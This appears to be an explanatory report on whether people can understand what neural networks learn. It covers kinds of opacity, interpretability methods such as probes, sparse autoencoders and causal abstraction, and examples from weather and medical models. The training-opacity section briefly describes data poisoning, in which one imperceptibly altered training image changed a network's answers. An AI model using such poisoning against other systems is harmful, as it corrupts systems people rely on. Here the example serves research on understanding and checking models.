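# Can people understand the patterns that machines learn? Opacity, causality and intention in machine prediction

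## How machines learn patterns, and three questions about them

In machine learning, programmers supply examples and a procedure for adjusting a computer program, and the program's rules for the task come from these. Hospitals use such programs to find disease in scans, and weather services use them to track storms. Many of these programs predict well, although nobody, including their builders, can state the patterns behind the predictions. Scientists and philosophers disagree about whether a prediction that no one can explain counts as knowledge. Much of the argument depends on how the programs work, and a network with nine adjustable numbers can show the basics.

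The builders start with examples, each of which pairs an input, such as today's winds and air pressure, with the correct answer, such as tomorrow's winds. The model is the trained system that turns inputs into predictions, and its parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. These usually start out random, so the first predictions are useless. As *Big data* (Succi and Coveney, 2019) describes the procedure, the program compares each output with the correct answer, adds up the discrepancies into one measure of error, and changes the parameters to reduce it. A common measure is E = ½ Σ (y − d)², where y is the output, d is the correct answer and the sum runs over all the examples. An output of 0.8 where the correct answer is 1 adds ½ × 0.2², or 0.02, to E.

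The program must also work out which way to move each parameter. Paul Werbos described what became the standard method in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but almost nobody noticed, according to the textbook chapter *Breaking Through*. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made it widely known. For every parameter w, the program calculates the slope ∂E/∂w, the rate at which the error E rises as w rises. It then changes w by −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε is a small step size. This lowers w if a slightly larger w would increase the error, and raises w if a slightly larger w would reduce the error. The program calculates the slopes nearest the output first and passes the results backwards through the network, hence the name back-propagation. Each round changes little, and training often takes thousands of rounds.

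A model with low error on its training examples may still fail on new ones. A program that stored every example would score perfectly on them but could not predict the next case. Succi and Coveney describe a more common fault, overfitting, in which a model reproduces its training data very well but fails as soon as the data grow even slightly. Builders therefore hold back some examples and test the model on those. A pattern here means a regularity in data that allows better-than-chance prediction of unseen cases, and success on the withheld examples is the evidence that a model has found one.

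### A network small enough to read

A stairwell light might have one switch at the bottom and another at the top, and be on when exactly one of them is up. Logicians call this relation "exclusive or". If all four combinations of switch positions are equally common, a person who can see only one switch does no better than a coin toss at guessing whether the light is on, because it is on half the time whether that switch is up or down.

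Weighting the two switches and adding the results does not help either. Suppose a unit turns on when w₁ times the first input plus w₂ times the second exceeds a threshold t. It must stay off when both switches are down, so t cannot be below zero. It must turn on when either switch alone is up, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. Since t is not negative, their sum also exceeds t, and the unit turns on when both switches are up, when it should stay off.

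The remedy is to add units, called hidden units, between the inputs and the output. *Breaking Through* gives an example with two hidden units that each add up the inputs. Unit A turns on when the sum exceeds 0.5, and unit B turns on when it exceeds 1.5. The output unit subtracts B from A and turns on when the result exceeds 0.5.

| Bottom switch | Top switch | Sum | A | B | A − B | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
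| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | off |

Each of the three units has two weights and a threshold, which makes nine parameters. A and B compute features. A feature is a property of the input that a model computes and uses, whether or not people have a word for it. Both features here are easy to describe in English. A responds when at least one switch is up, and B responds when both are up. Guessing from A alone gives the right answer in three cases out of four, although neither switch is any use by itself. A pattern can thus exist only in a combination of inputs. An investigator who checked the switches one at a time would conclude that neither had anything to do with the light, however long the record was.

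The nine numbers in the textbook's network were set by hand. Training can also find a solution, though not always the same one. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) describes training networks on this problem hundreds of times, using units with a smooth S-shaped response because an abrupt step has no useful slope to follow. In one run, after 558 passes through the four cases, the network's single hidden unit came on when *neither* input was on. One hidden unit was enough because the inputs were also connected directly to the output. Two of the runs got stuck at settings that gave 0.5, halfway between the two possible answers, for two of the four cases. On longer rows of inputs, where the output should be 1 for an odd number of 1s, training arrived at a scheme similar to the textbook's. One hidden unit came on when there were one or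 more 1s, another when there were two or more, and so on, and the output unit alternately added and subtracted them.

### From nine parameters to billions

The stairwell has only four cases, so none is left over for a test. The 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams contains a small example with a test. The researchers drew two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees yield 104 facts such as "this person has that person as an aunt". They trained a network on 100 of the facts, and it answered the other four correctly. Four facts make a very small test, but the network's hidden units are informative. The input had a separate unit for each person and carried no other information about anyone. After training, one hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another responded to a person's generation, and a third to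 the branch of the family. The researchers had put none of these features in, and they arose during training because they reduced the error.

Networks in current use work on the same principle but are much larger. The largest have many billions of parameters, and a person reading one per second without stopping would need almost 32 years for each billion. Each parameter is as easy to read as the nine in the stairwell network, but the reader can no longer tell what a given one is for, because nobody chose the features and most of them depend on many parameters at once.

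Some of the features match human concepts. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), researchers trained a second network to re-express the internal activity of GraphCast, a weather model, as more readable features. One feature corresponded to tropical cyclones, and altering it changed the forecast in a physically consistent way. The paper leaves to later work the important question of how such features combine to produce a forecast.

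### Three questions about a prediction

A model's prediction raises three questions. The first is whether anyone knows that the prediction is true. The second is whether people understand the model, meaning that they can follow what matters for how it gets from input to output. When they cannot, the model is opaque, and there are several kinds of opacity. The third is whether people understand the target phenomenon, the part of the world that the prediction is about, through the model. Understanding something means, roughly, grasping how its parts depend on one another well enough to answer new questions about it.

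The stairwell network already shows that these are separate questions. Its predictions are right in every possible case, and anyone can understand it completely in ten minutes. But the network adds and subtracts, and nothing in an ordinary stairwell circuit does. Two wires run between the switches, each switch connects to one wire or the other, and current flows when both switches are touching the same wire. A person who understood the network still couldn't use it to work out what happens to the light if one of the wires breaks. The network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained in 1985 makes the same predictions using a different feature, and it doesn't resemble the wiring any more closely.

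Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, turn this into a general argument. Scientists check whether a model is reliable by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and whether an explanation of the model is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison involves examining how the phenomenon itself works, so even perfect results on both would not show that the model works the way the world does. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful account of a reliable model can suggest hypotheses, but showing that a hypothesis is correct requires something beyond these comparisons, such as an established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon. In the stairwell example, only someone who opened the wall or cut a wire could tell which account of the light was right.

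The answers are different for a hurricane forecast. In early October 2026, Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reported that conventional forecasting models had at first pointed further west, towards southeastern Louisiana, while a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind indicated the western Florida Panhandle from the start. One correct forecast could be luck, but forecasters had better grounds for trusting the model. The US National Hurricane Center had been using it since the previous year, and by the end of the 2025 season it already ranked among the best at predicting both the path and the strength of storms. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model gives up to an extra day of warning.

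So people in Florida had good reason to believe the forecast. It is more doubtful that anyone understood the model. Google DeepMind has made it open source, but a reader cannot tell just from a large network's parameters which combinations of them produced a given track, and the work on GraphCast suggests that the available answers are only partial. Meteorologists understood a good deal about the storm, since they have long known from physics and observation that the surrounding winds steer a hurricane. The forecast added a prediction of where Isaias would land, but did not explain why it would not land in Louisiana.

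### The end of theory and the end of insight

Some people have welcomed prediction without understanding. In 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor in chief of the magazine *Wired*, published an essay called "The End of Theory". According to *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (2020), Anderson argued that correlations drawn from enough data would suffice, without models or hypotheses. By "models" he meant the ones scientists write down based on a theory, whereas this report also counts a trained network as a model.

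Even Peter Norvig, the Google research director whom Anderson cited, did not hold this view. Anderson's essay credited him with saying that one can increasingly succeed without models. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig called the statement silly, denied having made it, and reported that Anderson later admitted, "I was going for a reaction." Norvig objected that data alone never yield a prediction. If a coin lands heads 513 times in 1,000, forecasting a 51.3% chance of heads next time assumes that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold has no effect on coins. In the stairwell example, too, someone had to decide that the two switches were the inputs worth recording.

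Succi and Coveney add that false correlations multiply faster than true ones as a data set grows. For example, a thousand unrelated quantities form 499,500 pairs, and a check that wrongly finds a pattern one time in a hundred will flag about 5,000 of them. This is a strong objection to trawling through data for correlations, but a weaker one to a model that has passed a test on unseen cases, where most coincidences fail. In the social sciences, Anderson's forecast has done badly for a different reason. According to *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025), the revolution that did arrive there was the spread of methods for inferring causes, and researchers did not take up judging theories by their predictions.

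Norvig thought Anderson had missed a better subject, which was how hard it can be to understand a complex model. The mathematician Steven Strogatz had already raised this worry in 2006. Horgan recounts in *The End of Insight* that Strogatz was thinking of computer-assisted proofs when he warned that "we're less and less able to understand why" a result is true, and that he expected the problem to spread to the sciences. In 2018, after the program AlphaZero had beaten the strongest chess engine, Strogatz imagined machines that would explain their discoveries to people for a while and then move beyond anything people could follow.

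Prediction without explanation is ancient. The World Economic Forum's *What does artificial intelligence mean for the future of science?* describes how astronomers used Ptolemy's circles within circles for more than a thousand years and forecast the planets' movements rather well without knowing why the planets moved as they did. But Ptolemy's followers could work through every step of the calculation, an ability Strogatz feared people would also lose.

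Not every scientist minds that models are opaque. In *AI's black box problem*, Malone interviews David Sutherland, a theoretical physicist who ranks being able to reproduce a model's results above being able to interpret them. The statistician Leo Breiman had long before distinguished modelling that aims at a simple picture of how inputs relate to outcomes from modelling that aims only to predict. Building on Breiman, *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) concludes that opacity obstructs only a narrow set of scientific goals, so long as scientists have agreed ways of checking the predictions. How narrow that set is depends on the science. Malone describes particle physicists who train networks on ordinary collisions and use them to flag odd ones. A reliable network is enough for that job, but a physicist who wants to explain what made a collision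 odd has to investigate further.

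## What is hidden in an opaque model, and from whom

Imagine a hospital that uses a network to estimate the probability of cancer from a lung scan. The network has 20 million parameters, its makers trained it on 100,000 scans, and it does well on new ones. The patient, the radiologist, the regulator and the engineer who built it would each find something different about it hard to understand. Philosophers and social scientists have proposed several ways to classify these gaps. The distinctions matter because a remedy for one gap may do nothing for another.

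### Knowing every step

Most later writers start from the definition of epistemic opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know at t all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which are roughly the steps that matter for knowing that the result is right. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, in which a machine works through the consequences of a set of equations.

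Ordinary opacity depends on what a person knows at the time. A radiologist who can't understand the classifier's code may be able to after a programming course. Essential opacity is harder to remove, but it also depends on who is trying to understand the model. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, takes "given the nature of X" to refer to the actual limits on the amount and complexity of information a person can process. A creature with a far larger memory might understand a model that no human can.

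Even a calculation that involves no learning can be opaque. If a computer adds up a trillion whole numbers, anyone who can add could check any one step, but checking them all at one step per second, day and night, would take about 31,700 years. If every addition matters, the sum is essentially opaque to every human being. A million people could divide the work and finish in under twelve days, though none of them would know all the steps. Humphreys sees a parallel with large scientific collaborations, in which no one person understands the whole, but he holds that groups can't follow most simulations either.

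The process is opaque here, but there may be another way to reach the answer. If the numbers happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on up to a trillion, the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives their total, 500,000,000,000,500,000,000,000, in a minute. Humphreys likewise allows that the opacity of a simulation would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to its equations.

By this definition the lung classifier is in the same position as the sum. It multiplies, adds and applies a simple response curve, and each operation is elementary. But image networks reuse their parameters across a picture, so one scan might require four billion multiplications, more than anyone could check in a lifetime.

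Yet the sum seems much less mysterious than the classifier, and the definition does not explain why. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds it unclear which steps count as relevant. The sum can be described as a single step, "add these numbers", which everyone knows, or as a trillion steps, and it is doubtful that each of those matters. Durán and Formanek had tried to repair the definition by calling a process opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand. Beisbart replies by imagining a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation. Susan may still not grasp why a value at one step followed from the values before it, or be able to say what would have happened if one of them had been different. Beisbart proposes that a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

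This does separate the two cases. Someone who has checked none of the trillion additions still knows that raising one of the numbers by 5 would raise the total by 5. But anyone would have to alter the scan and run the network again to find out how a slightly rounder shadow would change the probability of cancer. A system with simple rules can also be opaque in this way. Beisbart's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. People struggle to understand how its patterns arise.

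### What disclosure and training can cure

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people find machine-learning systems opaque. The owner may keep the system secret, the person may lack the technical training to read it, or the system may work on a scale that does not suit human reasoning. The lung classifier's manufacturer might refuse to release its parameters, but a regulator could force their release. A radiologist who then received the files could not read them, but could learn to or hire someone who can. An engineer with the files and the training would still have four billion multiplications to follow. Greif, citing Burrell, notes that the requirements of mathematical optimisation conflict with those of human interpretability. Training changes the parameters in whatever way reduces the error, whether or not people can read the result.

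The engineer may also be looking in the wrong place. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2022), Kathleen Creel distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm, of the code that implements it, and of how that code runs on particular hardware and data. Suppose the classifier gives a healthy patient a 90% chance of cancer. The fault may lie in the rule the network learned, in a programmer's mistake in the code that shrinks the scans, or in one clinic's scanner, which saved its images with black and white reversed. Reading the code would expose the programmer's mistake, and records of the run would expose the reversed images, but neither would explain the learned rule. Creel advises looking for the kind of transparency that the task requires, so a technician trying to find a corrupted image should start with records of the run and would have little use for a theory of the network.

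A classifier's answers depend partly on factors outside the network. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* stresses that people choose the data and decide what counts as success. For a cancer classifier, precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real cancers that it catches. A team that is especially worried about missing tumours will favour recall and accept more false alarms, a decision that affects every patient and that the team can explain in a paragraph.

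### Which properties make a network hard to read

Anders Søgaard, of the University of Copenhagen, asked which properties of networks cause the opacity that remains after disclosure. He first distinguished two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, an input leads to a given output. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how the training data led to its parameters. A doctor can explain a diagnosis in either way, by pointing to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour or by recalling earlier patients with the same symptoms.

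Other writers had blamed five properties of neural networks for their opacity. Søgaard tested each property by asking whether adding it to a small, readable model, such as a short list of if-then rules, would make the model opaque.

| Property | Meaning | Test case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A very large number of parameters | A rule list with a million branches | Inference-opaque |
| Continuity | Quantities on a sliding scale | "If taller than 150 cm and older than 15, then yes" | Readable |
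| Nonlinearity | Doubling an input need not double its effect | Income tax with a threshold | Readable |
| Instrumentality | Internal quantities that have no meaning in advance | Volume times density, used as one quantity | Readable |
| Incrementality | Learning from small batches, one after another | A network with two parameters | Training-opaque |

Anyone can read the two-parameter network, but it is still opaque because millions of examples may have nudged each parameter, in a random order that nobody recorded. Søgaard exempts the few step-by-step training methods that guarantee the same result whatever order the examples come in.

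The stairwell network supports Søgaard's view of nonlinearity and instrumentality. It is nonlinear, and Rumelhart and colleagues trained such networks without specifying what the hidden units should represent, yet people could interpret the results. Søgaard also suggests that no small model is inference-opaque.

Size alone may not make a model opaque. Suppose the lung classifier gave each of a million pixels its own weight and added up the results. Søgaard would call it opaque, because nobody could hold so many weights in mind. But anyone could look up what brightening a single pixel would do. In a network with many layers, that effect depends on the other pixels and usually can't be described briefly. If understanding a model includes being able to say what such changes would do, as Beisbart thinks, size hinders understanding most when the parts interact.

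### Why a complete record of training is not enough

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that keeping records of training does not remove training-opacity, because researchers can have the code, the data and every setting and still not understand why training took the course it did. They call this learning opacity and trace it to three features that training shares with complex systems in nature.

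One is sensitivity to the starting point. Biologists model the size of a population with the rule xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ). After ten rounds, x is about 0.530 if it starts at 0.51, but about 0.996 if it starts at 0.52. The evidence Stein and Raidl cite for networks is about the range from which researchers draw the random starting parameters. Glorot and Bengio found that, with one common type of unit, changing this range could shift the error on unseen cases by up to 12 percentage points. Kaiming He and colleagues trained a network successfully from one range but could not train it at all from another.

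Training also involves feedback, because the slope that decides how one parameter changes depends on the current values of the others. Every change alters the slopes for the next round, so nobody can work out the path of one parameter without tracking the others. Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why researchers have no usable theory of how the parameters of realistic networks develop. Researchers instead generalise from experiments, and some of their findings have failed to replicate.

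The last feature is sensitivity to the training data and their order. Bengio and colleagues taught a network to classify shapes, starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles before moving on to less regular ones. Its performance on new shapes depended on when they made the switch. Koh and Liang altered a single training image so slightly that people could not see the difference, and the resulting network gave different answers on 16 of 30 test images. A radiologist who looked through all 100,000 lung scans could therefore miss an altered one that changed the network's answers.

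Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, since networks without these features would not learn as they do. But their own examples suggest that people can still understand some of what goes wrong in training. Researchers know that some starting ranges are bad because they push units onto the flat parts of their response curves, where there is almost no slope to follow, so the parameters barely move. This short, general explanation accounts for something that once looked mysterious. Similarly, meteorologists cannot follow every gust of wind, but they know why winter is colder than summer. Stein and Raidl recommend looking for such coarser descriptions. The engineer might never trace one patient's wrong result back through the training, but could still learn why such networks tend to go wrong.

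### How it learned and what it learned

The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes between not knowing how a network adjusts itself to data (h-opacity) and not knowing what it has learned from them (w-opacity). He argues that the two are independent because researchers can reduce either one without affecting the other.

One of his examples comes from particle physics. Chang and colleagues trained a network to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions. They then reweighted the data so that one quantity, such as the particle's mass, no longer carried any information, and measured how far the network's performance fell. In one version of the test, removing the mass reduced performance to chance. In another, they also had to remove a quantity related to the angles at which particles flew out. They found out what the network used without studying how its parameters had changed.

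A hospital could do the same. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* describes the danger that a network will sort scans into "cancer" and "non-cancer" using non-medical information in the image. If the scanner prints its name in a corner, and the cancer ward has its own scanner, the name predicts cancer well. The hospital could blank out the corner of every scan and test the classifier again. A large drop in accuracy would show that the classifier had been using the name. But someone would first have to suspect that the corner matters, whereas Chang and colleagues knew which quantities to try because they were working with simulated data that they already understood.

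Boge expects the most trouble when scientists are exploring and have no labels to give the network. Suppose the hospital trains a second model to sort unlabelled lung scans into groups, and one group matches no known disease. The group might reflect a new disease or a quirk of the scanners. Doctors would need a good account of lung disease to interpret it, but they built the model to improve that account. *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) calls it "semantic opacity" when people need theoretical assumptions about a subject to interpret a model that is supposed to inform them about that subject. The paper argues that techniques for making models more interpretable are poorly suited to this problem.

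Humphreys moved in a similar direction in 2017, when he and Ramón Alvarado defined opacity for representations as well as processes. According to Beisbart, they call a representation opaque if people cannot examine and understand how it describes a system, or cannot do so for the rules that lead from one state of the system to the next. In a traditional scientific model, most symbols stand for one thing each, such as a mass or a temperature. In a network, many units together may represent one feature, and each unit may help to represent many features. The lung classifier might represent a growth's spiky edge through thousands of units that also respond to ribs. Alvarado and Humphreys suggest that some of these representations may match no familiar concept and remain permanently unknowable.

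Humphreys and Søgaard seem to disagree here. A small and accurate enough summary would make the classifier readable if size is the only real obstacle, although Søgaard concedes that shorter summaries tend to be less faithful. But if unfamiliar concepts are a separate obstacle, even a short summary might contain a term that no doctor could interpret. Some internal features match human concepts, as GraphCast's cyclone feature does, and researchers are developing tools to find more of them, but identifying these features does little to explain the others.

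For the hospital, the various kinds of opacity call for quite different remedies.

| What someone does not know | Kind of opacity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The parameters and training data | Secrecy | Disclosure |
| How to read them | Lack of training | Education or expert help |
| Whether the program distorts the scans | Code | Disclosure and a careful check |
| What happened to this patient's scan | Run | Records |
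| Why, in general, scans lead to the results they do | Scale, inference-opacity | Partial: simpler summaries that lose detail |
| Why training produced these parameters | Training-opacity, learning opacity | Partial: records and general explanations |
| Whether the classifier uses the tumour or the scanner's name | What it learned | Experiments, if someone suspects the right feature |
| What a spread-out internal feature stands for | Representational opacity | Uncertain: new tools and perhaps new concepts |
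| Whether an unfamiliar group of scans is a disease | Semantic opacity | More knowledge of lung disease |

This leaves open whether doctors can learn about lung cancer itself from an opaque classifier. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that opacity is not the main obstacle.

### Doctors are opaque too

A radiologist's brain is no easier to understand than a network, and Søgaard argues that people are, in practice, more opaque than networks. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder, have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When Mary diagnoses it in another patient with bushy eyebrows, the patient suspects that his eyebrows influenced her. A medical board would struggle to find out whether they did, and Mary may not know herself, since people's reports about their own minds are often unreliable. Engineers could print out every calculation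 in a network and store every example it learned from, but nobody has a full record of Mary's experience. If Søgaard is right, it would be odd to reject the lung classifier for being opaque when doctors are more opaque.

A defender of doctors can accept all this and point out that doctors share concepts with the people around them, so others can discuss their reasons, which they can't do with a bare 90% probability of cancer. Suppose a radiologist suspects cancer because a growth has a spiky edge. A colleague can look at the same spot, disagree about the edge, or ask whether an old scar might look similar, and the radiologist can say what further test would settle the matter. They can do this without access to anyone's neurons. Even if the radiologist is mistaken about what prompted the suspicion, and it was really the patient's cough, the spiky edge is still evidence, and others can judge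 how strong it is.

This defence works best when experts can put their reasons into words. A radiologist with thirty years' experience may recognise a tumour at a glance but be able to say little about how. Some AI systems can answer questions in plain English, although a fluent answer may not describe the calculation that produced the output. An investigator can also run the classifier on the same scan a thousand times, changing one detail each time, without the earlier runs affecting the later ones. Doctors can't be tested this way, because someone like Mary would soon guess the purpose of the test if she kept seeing the same patient with one feature changed.

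## Whether inspecting a network's internals explains its predictions

Engineers have full access to the lung classifier, which nobody has to a doctor's brain. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) adds that mathematics and code specify a network completely, whereas physicists have to ask whether their equations match the material things they study. But a fully specified network is still hard to understand. Researchers have tried to understand networks by scoring the inputs, reading concepts from the internal activity, splitting that activity into simpler features, and altering it to see whether the output changes.

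### Which inputs mattered

A radiologist who doubts the classifier will probably ask which part of the scan it responded to. Attribution methods give every pixel a score. A simple method calculates how fast the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, which is the same kind of slope that training uses for parameters. Software then colours the scan according to the scores. If the scanner's name were strongly coloured, the hospital would have a reason to try blanking it out.

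Scores are harder to interpret when inputs work in combination. Another common method starts from a neutral input, puts in the real values one at a time, and averages the change in output that each value makes over every possible order. Suppose both switches in the stairwell network are up, and the neutral input is both down. Raising the bottom switch first changes the output from 0 to 1, and raising it second changes the output from 1 to 0, so its average score is zero. The top switch also scores zero. The scores correctly add up to zero, since the output is 0 both with the switches down and with them up, but it would be wrong to conclude that the switches don't matter, because moving either one would turn the light on.

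*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) cites several critics who argue that attribution cannot work at all, and warns that researchers tend to find the human-like properties they hope to see. This is too pessimistic in the case of the scanner's name, where a coloured map could save the hospital from a serious mistake. But the map only suggests what to test, and does not show what the network did with the pixels.

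### Reading concepts from internal activity

A spiky edge is a pattern of many pixels, so a map that marks individual pixels cannot show whether the classifier detects the pattern. To find out, researchers can train a probe, a small model that predicts a concept from the network's internal activity while the network stays fixed. Radiologists would label some scans "spiky" and others "smooth" to train the probe. If the probe can then predict the labels of new scans from the activity in one layer, that layer contains information about spikiness.

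The network may not use the information that a probe finds, though. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one unit to a language model. The unit registers whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, and it has no outgoing connections. A probe could read gender from it perfectly, but deleting the unit would not change the model's output.

A powerful probe can also compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the network. If a probe with two hidden units is trained directly on the positions of the stairwell switches, it will learn to detect whether exactly one switch is up, even though nothing computed that before the probe. Researchers argued for years about how complex a probe should be and never settled the matter, according to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025).

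*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets a higher standard for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information for its task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the thing. If the classifier's "spiky" activity occurred in response to a smooth growth and raised the predicted probability of cancer, the doctors could explain the false alarm as a misreading of the edge. A successful probe shows only that the first condition is met.

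Probes also miss anything that nobody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of second network that researchers trained on GraphCast, needs no labels. It learns to rewrite each state of a layer as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands, so that the original state can be recovered from those few. People then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and name it, for example "tropical cyclone".

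The name given to a feature is a hypothesis and may fit only roughly. In 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity tracked fairly well whether a sentence was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues think it is more accurate to call this a machine concept that overlaps with the human one, and they would give it a new word. Hill, in *Bigger than a Blackbox*, asks why anyone would expect a dog classifier to contain a unit for "wet nose". People once explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, but it would be astonishing to find those four inside a network today. Hill concludes that the search for meaningful units is misguided. That goes too far, given GraphCast's cyclone feature, but the argument is a good reason to check what a feature does before trusting its name.

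### Changing an internal state

Watching a network, however long, may not reveal what it relies on. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes networks that were trained on up to 60,000 pictures of digits and made no errors on withheld pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers changed only a digit or only its colour, the outputs disagreed with a rule based on shape half the time, because the networks had learned to go by colour.

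Researchers can intervene inside the network in the same way, by deleting, strengthening or replacing a feature. If the output changes, that internal state affects the prediction. Researchers did this with the cyclone feature in GraphCast. An arbitrary value might push a network into a condition that never arises in use, so researchers often record part of the network's activity on one input and paste it into a run on a different input. This is called an interchange intervention.

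An interchange intervention shows that an internal state affects a network's output. To explain what the network as a whole is doing, researchers also need a hypothesis about how its parts work together.

### When a network implements an algorithm

Psychologists sometimes show a child or a chimpanzee two pairs of pictures and ask whether the relation within the first pair is the same as the relation within the second. The answer is yes if the pictures match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks the left pair for a match, then the right pair, and then compares the results. A neural network can also learn the task, but it may not use this algorithm.

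Causal abstraction offers a way to test whether someone has correctly identified the part of a network that holds a particular result. Suppose an algorithm checks whether the items in each of two pairs match, then answers yes if the two results are the same. In the first input, the left pair is a diamond and a square, and the right pair is two smiling faces. Only the right pair matches, so the algorithm answers no. It also answers no to a second input, in which only the left pair matches. If the right pair's result from the second case, "different", is put into the first case, both results are "different" and the algorithm answers yes. If someone has correctly identified the part of the network that holds the right pair's result, copying that part's values from the second case into the first should make the network answer yes too, even though it answered no to both original inputs.

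On this view, a network implements an algorithm if the two agree under all such interventions. In symbols, τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)), where L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The map τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates the interventions. Altering the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the alteration and running the altered algorithm. In practice, researchers try many swaps and report the percentage on which the two agree. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement alone does not show where in the network each step takes place, so a stricter version of the definition assigns each step its own part of the network.

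Geiger and colleagues built an example by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ stand for the two pictures on the left. One unit holds x₁ − x₂ when that is positive and zero otherwise, and another does the same for x₂ − x₁. No single unit means "same", but both units are zero exactly when the pictures match, so together they carry out the algorithm's first step.

When researchers looked in a trained network for groups of units that matched the steps of the three-step algorithm, they found none. They found matches only after rotating the axes used to describe the units' activity. Suppose the activity of two units is plotted as a point on a map, with one unit running east and the other north. The quantity that matters may run north-east, and turning the axes lines one of them up with it. After this modest change, the network behaved as the algorithm predicted.

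### Matching any network to any algorithm

Allowing a rotation raises the question of which other translations to allow. In 2025 Sutter and colleagues proved that if any translation is allowed, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm for the task it performs. The theorem's conditions are mild. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts and digital images are. In every layer, different inputs must produce different states, and each possible output must be reachable from some state. The network must be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps, and it must perform the task correctly.

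If every input puts the network in a distinct state, someone could write an enormous codebook that lists each state with the values of the algorithm's variables it stands for. They could also assign each swap a new state that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. The codebook need not have anything to do with how the network normally gets from one state to the next.

The experiments went further than the theorem. The researchers used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the names appear. With a flexible translation, they matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained language models whose parameters were still random. These models couldn't do the task, so the ability must have come from the translation, as it came from the powerful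 probe in the stairwell example.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem decades ago, arguing that claims that a physical system carries out a computation become trivial if any mapping is allowed. Geiger and colleagues accept the new result but deny that it ruins causal abstraction. They argue that even a contrived translation gives an engineer a way to control the network, so the network does implement the algorithm in a minimal sense. Most facts of this kind explain very little. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do in cases that were not used to construct the explanation.

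The experiments support them on this. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on one set of names and tested it on another, the match largely disappeared. A translation that had captured how the model finds the right name should work whether the name is Juana or Maria. Huang and colleagues, whose work Geiger and colleagues cite, found that locating meaningful variables inside models helped to predict the models' behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

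Another remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations and other linear maps, which just weight and add activities. In the language model with 410 million parameters, the flexible translation matched perfectly even before training. The match under a linear map instead improved roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as one would expect if the map reflected something the model had learned. But networks don't necessarily store information linearly, and researchers have found small networks that do not.

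Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* begins with an absurd rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". No competent language model follows this rule. But a model may have one direction in its activity that separates "man" from "woman" and another that switches the verb from "is" to "are". A linear map can join these directions so that copying over the gender changes the verb, even though the connection comes from the map. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

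The researchers found a more worrying case when they studied how a language model adds numbers. In 27 + 64 = 91, the units add up to 11, so a 1 carries over to the tens. In 18 + 11 = 29, nothing carries. Copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer to 81, and with a suitable linear map they could reliably change the model's answers in this way. They seemed to have found where the model stores the carried 1. However, when they removed that part of the model's activity, its accuracy on such sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop is not conclusive, but it is strong evidence that the model normally adds in some other way.

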